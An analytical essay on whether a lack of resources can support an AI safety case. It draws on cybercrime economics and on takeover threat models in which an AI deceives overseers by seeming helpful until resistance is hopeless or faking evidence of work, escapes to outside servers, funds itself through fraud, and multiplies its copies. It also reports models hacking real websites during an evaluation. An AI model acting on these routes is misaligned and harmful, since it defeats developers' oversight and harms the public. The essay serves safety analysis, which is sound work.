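### Why nearly free attacks do limited harm

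If access is cheap and AI can supply skill, it may seem surprising that cybercrime doesn't do far more damage. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) describe an older version of this puzzle. Most internet users ignored most security advice, yet fewer than 5% a year had an account hijacked.

Their explanation is that an attacker who goes after millions of strangers cannot study each one to find a weakness. The attack has to pay on average:

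expected profit = (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *pₙGₙ*) − *C*

Here *s* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, *pᵢ* is the chance that person *i* falls victim, *Gᵢ* is what the attacker would gain from that person, and *C* is the cost of attacking all *n* people. Careful people lower the average gain, and if they lower it enough, nobody attacks and careless people escape as well.

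Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, and that software could discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Only one customer in a million is then vulnerable. If 100 attackers have the same idea and share the proceeds, a $100 account brings each of them $1 for every million people they try. The attack loses money unless it costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per person.

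Even a successful intrusion may earn little. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in an irreversible form. A thief can use each mule only once or twice, which makes recruiting mules harder than stealing passwords. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

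This argument applies only to attackers who want money from strangers. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers with other motives and the persistent, well-resourced groups that pursue one target. The exclusion matters because attackers can gain far less than their victims lose. WannaCry's ransoms, for instance, were tiny compared with the damage. An attacker who wants to cause damage, as a misaligned AI might, only has to afford the attack, not profit from it.

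### When AI lowers the cost per target

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Targeted attacks make sense only against unusually valuable victims whom the attacker can identify in advance. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this tradeoff by letting attackers tailor an attack to each of a million victims. AI could also make obscure software worth attacking. Criminals have mostly ignored small programs because finding a flaw in one with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with ten million, but not 1,000 times less.

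A research prototype gives an idea of the possible costs. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that AI could run an extortion attack from beginning to end for about $0.70. Suppose a person would have spent ten hours on the same work at $60 an hour, that access costs $439, and that 28% of victims pay, which was the rate in 2025. The smallest ransom worth demanding is then

- with a person doing the work, ($439 + $600) ÷ 0.28 ≈ $3,700
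- with AI, ($439 + $0.70) ÷ 0.28 ≈ $1,600

AI cuts the minimum by more than half, which exposes many smaller victims. The minimum falls no further because buying access now makes up nearly all of the cost. With or without AI, the real minimum would be higher, since some purchased access would not work and some attacks would fail.

Cheaper attempts also reduce the need to choose victims well. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must therefore find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest, and finding one is extremely hard. If AI made each attempt 100 times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only five times as common.

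Some obstacles would remain even if attempts became cheaper. Banks could still reverse transfers, and if every criminal has the same AI, more of them will compete for the same victims. AI can also cost more than what it replaces. When Carlini, Nasr and colleagues compared ways of searching a company's old emails for sensitive information, AI cost $60 to $100 and ordinary software cost $1.50, though the AI found much more. They thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected falling prices to change that.

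### Which stages of an attack are expensive

How much AI saves attackers depends on which parts of an attack require the most resources. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's method for studying this. They think the main danger is a "cost collapse", in which AI makes it easy to carry out stages that used to require a lot of time or expertise.

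Their method starts with a set of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. They chose the attacks by drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then look for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. At each bottleneck, they test how well a model does the work, then combine the results to estimate how much the model would reduce the resources the attack takes.

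To find the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major cyberattacks, including WannaCry, NotPetya and Stuxnet. They assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. On average, they estimated that preparing the malicious software would take 36% of the resources, gathering information about the target 19%, and carrying out the attack's final aim 18%. The rest would go to four other stages.

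Suppose AI made both preparing the software and gathering information ten times cheaper. Their combined cost would fall from 55% of the original total to 5.5%, but the whole attack would still cost about half as much as before. The final stage would then make up about 35% of the remaining cost. If AI cannot help with work that makes up a share *x* of the original cost, it can never make the attack more than 1/*x* times cheaper.

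The survey's dollar figures overstate most criminals' costs because Rodriguez and colleagues priced labor at $500,000 a year, at least 20 times what Conti paid. Each stage's share of the total cost is more useful, but the shares come only from attacks that succeeded. Logging in with a stolen password takes almost no effort, so this stage would make up little of a successful attack's cost even if hundreds of other attackers had failed because they had no password. The method is therefore better at finding where AI saves labor than at finding where attackers fail for lack of access.

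Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, and its testers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is out of date, because models have since completed AISI's entire simulated attack on a company network.

### Defenders, detection and people who refuse

Defenders also affect what an attack can achieve. Ransomware groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but the payments that Chainalysis traced came to about $820 million, almost the same as its first count for 2024. Average income per claimed attack fell by about a third. The Record reports that Chainalysis credits better responses by companies, pressure from regulators, and police operations that split large gangs into smaller, less competent ones. Damage to victims did not necessarily fall with the criminals' income. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover happened that year, and refusing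 to pay does not stop an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

Detection can matter more than money because it limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught. Even with an unlimited budget, the chance of succeeding before being caught is only about 17%. Running many copies of an AI system at once helps only if catching one does not expose the others. A developer that notices one copy misbehaving can shut down every copy on its own servers, but not copies running elsewhere.

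Anyone an attacker recruits may refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. If each of ten helpers has an independent 5% chance of informing the police, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. With two helpers, it is about 10%. AI can weaken this safeguard without replacing every helper, by reducing the number of people who have to know about the plan. The safeguard is also weaker when helpers don't understand what they are doing, as with many money mules.

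## Do cheap harms defeat the argument from lack of resources?

If money is rarely what stops an attacker, a safety case that relies on an AI system's lack of money looks weak. The objection can be set out in five steps:

1. The resource claim covers every serious harm, so each one must require more than the system can obtain.
2. A single serious harm that the system could afford and carry out would refute the claim.
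3. Some serious harms have cost attackers very little.
4. An AI system could carry out at least one such harm.
5. So a lack of resources cannot show by itself that the system is safe.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the wording of the claim. A developer who wants to defend the claim has to argue that the cheap harms were not bad enough to count, that an AI system could not repeat them, or that they were too rare to matter.

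### How bad the cheap harms were

| Level of harm | Documented cases that reached it | Lowest estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion lost | London and Madrid bombings, WannaCry, NotPetya, Change Healthcare, Jaguar Land Rover, Binance, Ukraine's airfield attack | Under £8,000 for London, perhaps $8,000 for WannaCry |
| Thousands killed, or at least $200 billion lost | September 11, the Manhattan Project, the Rwandan genocide | $400,000 to $500,000 for September 11 |
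| Humanity permanently loses control of its future | None | Unknown |

At the lowest level, step 3 is hard to dispute. A court might not count all the losses from the cyberattacks as property damage, but the two bombings would still qualify. Only one cheap case reached the middle level, and it needed 19 men who were willing to die. None of the attacks carried out from a keyboard came close to that level.

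There are no cases of the most severe harm, the collapse of civilization, so past budgets are a poor guide to its cost. Civilization survived two world wars, which suggests that a small sum would not be enough.

The objection is therefore much stronger for a developer who counts $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe than for one who worries only about human disempowerment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is close to the second position. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves California's thresholds to separate documents.

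Anthropic's August report also left cyberattacks out of its main threat models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. One reason to agree is that a theft too small to count as catastrophic can pay for a harm that does. An AI system that stole even 1% of what the Binance hackers took would have $63 million, which would make any earlier estimate of what it could afford out of date.

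### Whether an AI system could repeat them

The people behind the cheap attacks had bodies, and many had accomplices and legal identities. The London bombers carried their bombs onto trains. Rimasauskas registered a company and opened bank accounts. An AI system could do that only with a false identity or a person's help.

The cases that needed neither a person on the spot nor a registered company are WannaCry, NotPetya, Change Healthcare and probably Jaguar Land Rover. The Binance theft may also belong in this group, although someone had to pose as a chief executive on a video call. The fraudsters who robbed Arup did something similar with deepfakes.

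Even an attack made entirely online needs servers, which somebody has to rent. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that a model running outside the company would struggle to deal with a compute provider and any sources of money without arousing suspicion. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, sees less of an obstacle. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he points out that customers don't usually have to appear in person to rent server time. An AI system could impersonate a customer, sign contracts digitally and pay in cryptocurrency. Some deployed agents already have accounts and budgets, so they might not need to impersonate anyone.

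No published account describes an AI system causing $1 billion of damage on its own, so step 4 is unproven. But in a safety case the developer has the burden of proof, so the objector only needs to identify a plausible route to serious harm that the developer cannot rule out. Four past cyberattacks provide several such routes.

### One success in many attempts

The famous attacks were rare successes, and an attacker with $10,000 could not have counted on repeating them. How much comfort this gives depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

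1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an AI system has $250,000 and each attempt costs it $1,000, so that it can make 250 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for an even chance | Chance of at least one success in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 250,000 | About 173,000 | 0.1% |

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the whole time a system is in use. To stay within it, the developer would have to show that each attempt has less than about one chance in 250,000 of succeeding. Testing cannot realistically show this, because it would take about 750,000 trials without a success to be 95% confident that the chance was that low. At $1,000 each, those trials would cost $750 million.

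These figures assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, but they are often correlated in ways that help the defender. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a method of attack works on every target and a 99% chance that it works on none. Then 1,000 attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one. Attempts by copies of one model are probably more correlated than attempts by different people, because the copies all have the same blind spots.

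Defenders also learn from failed attempts. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure halves the chance for the next, the total chance of success never rises above about 2%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, and one who finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it against thousands of victims. A developer who relies on success being rare therefore needs evidence about how attempts affect one another, as well as an estimate of how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

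### Detection, adaptation and lasting control

Defenders of the resource claim can reply that an AI system would attract attention if it tried anything on a large scale. Hundreds of break-ins set off alarms, and large purchases of computing power leave records. Anthropic's February report adds that processors able to run the company's models are so valuable that many of its staff might notice unexplained use. The report also argues that if Claude were caught trying to copy itself to an outside server, the resulting reduction in risk might outweigh the damage from a successful escape.

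This reply depends on someone noticing. The February report rates monitoring of processor use as a weak safeguard. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would catch repeated attempts, because it had already missed something similar. During one evaluation, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

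Defenders adapt to attacks, but often slowly. Six weeks after WannaCry, NotPetya succeeded with the same exploit, although a fix had been available for more than three months. Adaptation is good evidence that an attacker can't repeat one method indefinitely, but weaker evidence that the attacker won't succeed once or twice before enough people respond.

A stronger reply is that the most severe harms would take far more resources. Causing $1 billion of damage may take only a morning, but to gain lasting control over humanity, an AI system would need electricity, replacement processors, factories and people or robots to run them. It would have to keep all of this running while billions of people had reason to stop it. No attack on record made with few resources has achieved anything close to such control, and a lack of resources looks like a serious obstacle to it.

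### Karnofsky's argument about copies

Karnofsky disputes this by comparing the compute needed to train an AI with the compute needed to run it. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Using estimates adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Then

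10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever had trained the system could therefore use the same compute to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That number equals between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently, so their number could keep growing. Karnofsky concludes that AI systems with no more than human abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it.

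The compute assumed for running each copy is plausible. At two operations per parameter for each token, 10¹⁴ operations a second would let a trillion-parameter model write 50 tokens a second. The estimated population is huge mainly because the assumed training compute is so large. If training took 10²⁶ operations, the same amount of compute could run about 32,000 copies for a year, which would be a large workforce but far smaller than the human population.

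It also matters who controls the compute. Running 300 million copies would fully occupy about 30 million Nvidia H100 processors for a year, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost roughly $800 billion. A system that had escaped to outside servers would start with far fewer processors. The 13 H100s that a trillion-parameter model needs would cost about $342,000 a year to rent and could run at most about 130 copies. The number of copies would have to double 21 times to reach 300 million, and the later doublings would be very hard to hide.

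Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest when the AI copies are already running on the developer's hardware. He expects this to be normal, since companies will want to run as many copies as they can for profit. The copies could fake evidence of useful work while using the servers for their own purposes, or recruit people to rent property where nobody would shut them down.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. That would leave a great deal of computing power unused, which he describes, in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could rent some of it, make money and multiply.

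The essay assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and work together to do so. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky guessed that coordination between AIs at different companies might be one of the main obstacles to this. He also thought that, historically, the side with 90% of the resources has usually won, so a few rogue systems might lose to a larger number of well-behaved ones. This argument is about resources, but it concerns how they are divided between the two sides, and it would hold only while most AI systems stayed loyal.

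In the same interview, Karnofsky suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to wait, being helpful and honest for years while people put it in charge of more and more, and to act only when resistance had become hopeless. Such a system would never need to raise money, because people would give it the resources.

Karnofsky's argument shows that a developer has to include its own data centers when it estimates what a system could obtain, though it doesn't show that a system with $250,000 could take over the world. The claim that a system lacks the resources to disempower humanity therefore depends on how well the developer controls its servers and how cautious the public is about what it hands over to the system.

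### What developers say about money

Anthropic has used a claim about resources in its published risk reports, though never as the main argument. The claim appears where the company considers whether a model could copy itself to an outside server and operate there independently.

| Report | Model | What it says about money | Weight given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Weak abilities limit how well it could "effectively fund itself" | Moderate |
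| *Risk Report*, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | It might be "shut down for lack of funds or due to technical errors" | Weak |
| Risk update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No separate entry | None |

Anthropic relied less on the claim as its models improved. In the April update, it still judged that a self-sustaining operation would probably be near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities, but it no longer listed a lack of funds as a reason for reassurance. It continued to give moderate weight to the argument that an escaped model could do relatively little serious harm. Mowshowitz rejects that argument for Model 2, an unreleased model described in the August report. He sees no reason to assume that its escape "would not be quite bad".

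Most of the reassurance in these reports comes from evidence that the models lack dangerous goals and that staff or software would notice misbehavior. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

Anthropic treats resources differently when it considers misuse by people. In the February report, it is concerned about individuals or small groups "with limited resources" using known chemical and biological weapons, and about "moderately resourced" attackers, such as teams with expert support, using new ones. The company uses the attackers' resources to decide which threats to study. Their lack of resources is no reason to think the model is safe, because the model might supply what they lack.

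### What a defensible claim would contain

A claim that a system lacks the resources to cause harm can still be useful if it covers one harm instead of all of them. Anyone making the claim should specify the harm and give ranges for the resources it requires and the resources the system could obtain. They should also identify which resource is most limiting, since it may not be money, and leave a safety margin for errors in both estimates.

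Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case should cover a limited period, after which regulators would reassess it, and that auditors should be able to revoke approval earlier if new evidence undermines it. Anthropic's pilot report lists events that would cast doubt on its conclusions, such as finding that a similar model could copy its own weights to an outside server. None of these events concerns a model's ability to earn money, although the report relied partly on that ability being weak.

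The following draft is for a harm that does seem to require large resources. The resource requirements are hypothetical, and a real claim would need evidence for them.

| Part of the claim | Draft |
|---|---|
| Harm | A copy of the model outside the developer's control builds new plants and produces enough nuclear material for a bomb |
| Cost of the harm | $180 million to $18 billion in 1996 prices: the upper figure is what the Manhattan Project spent on its two production sites, and the lower assumes that a modern newcomer needs 1% of that |
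| What the system could obtain | $250,000 to $10 million in the period covered |
| Limit that binds | Large plants and the workers to build and run them, which are hard to buy secretly |
| Safety margin | A factor of 18 between the lowest cost and the most the system could obtain |
| Expiry | After six months, or at once if the model earns more than $1 million in a test, gains control of industrial equipment, or a much cheaper production method appears |
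| Not covered | Theft of existing material or weapons, and help given to a government |

The money figures are the least certain part of this draft. In the earlier model, investment fraud with AI took $27 from victims for each dollar spent. If the system kept a fifth of that after laundering and reinvested it, its money would multiply by 5.4 each round. Starting from $250,000, it would have about $39 million after three rounds and $213 million after four, as long as it could find enough victims and helpers. It would then no longer be short of money, possibly within the six months if each round took only a few weeks. The argument from lack of resources would still have some force, because the system would have to build a large industrial site without anyone stopping it.

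Nobody could convincingly fill in the same table for a cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage. Past attacks on that scale may have cost anywhere from $8,000 to $10 million, and a system's budget of $250,000 is already within that range. The developer therefore couldn't claim a safety margin and would have to base the safety argument on access, monitoring or the system's goals.
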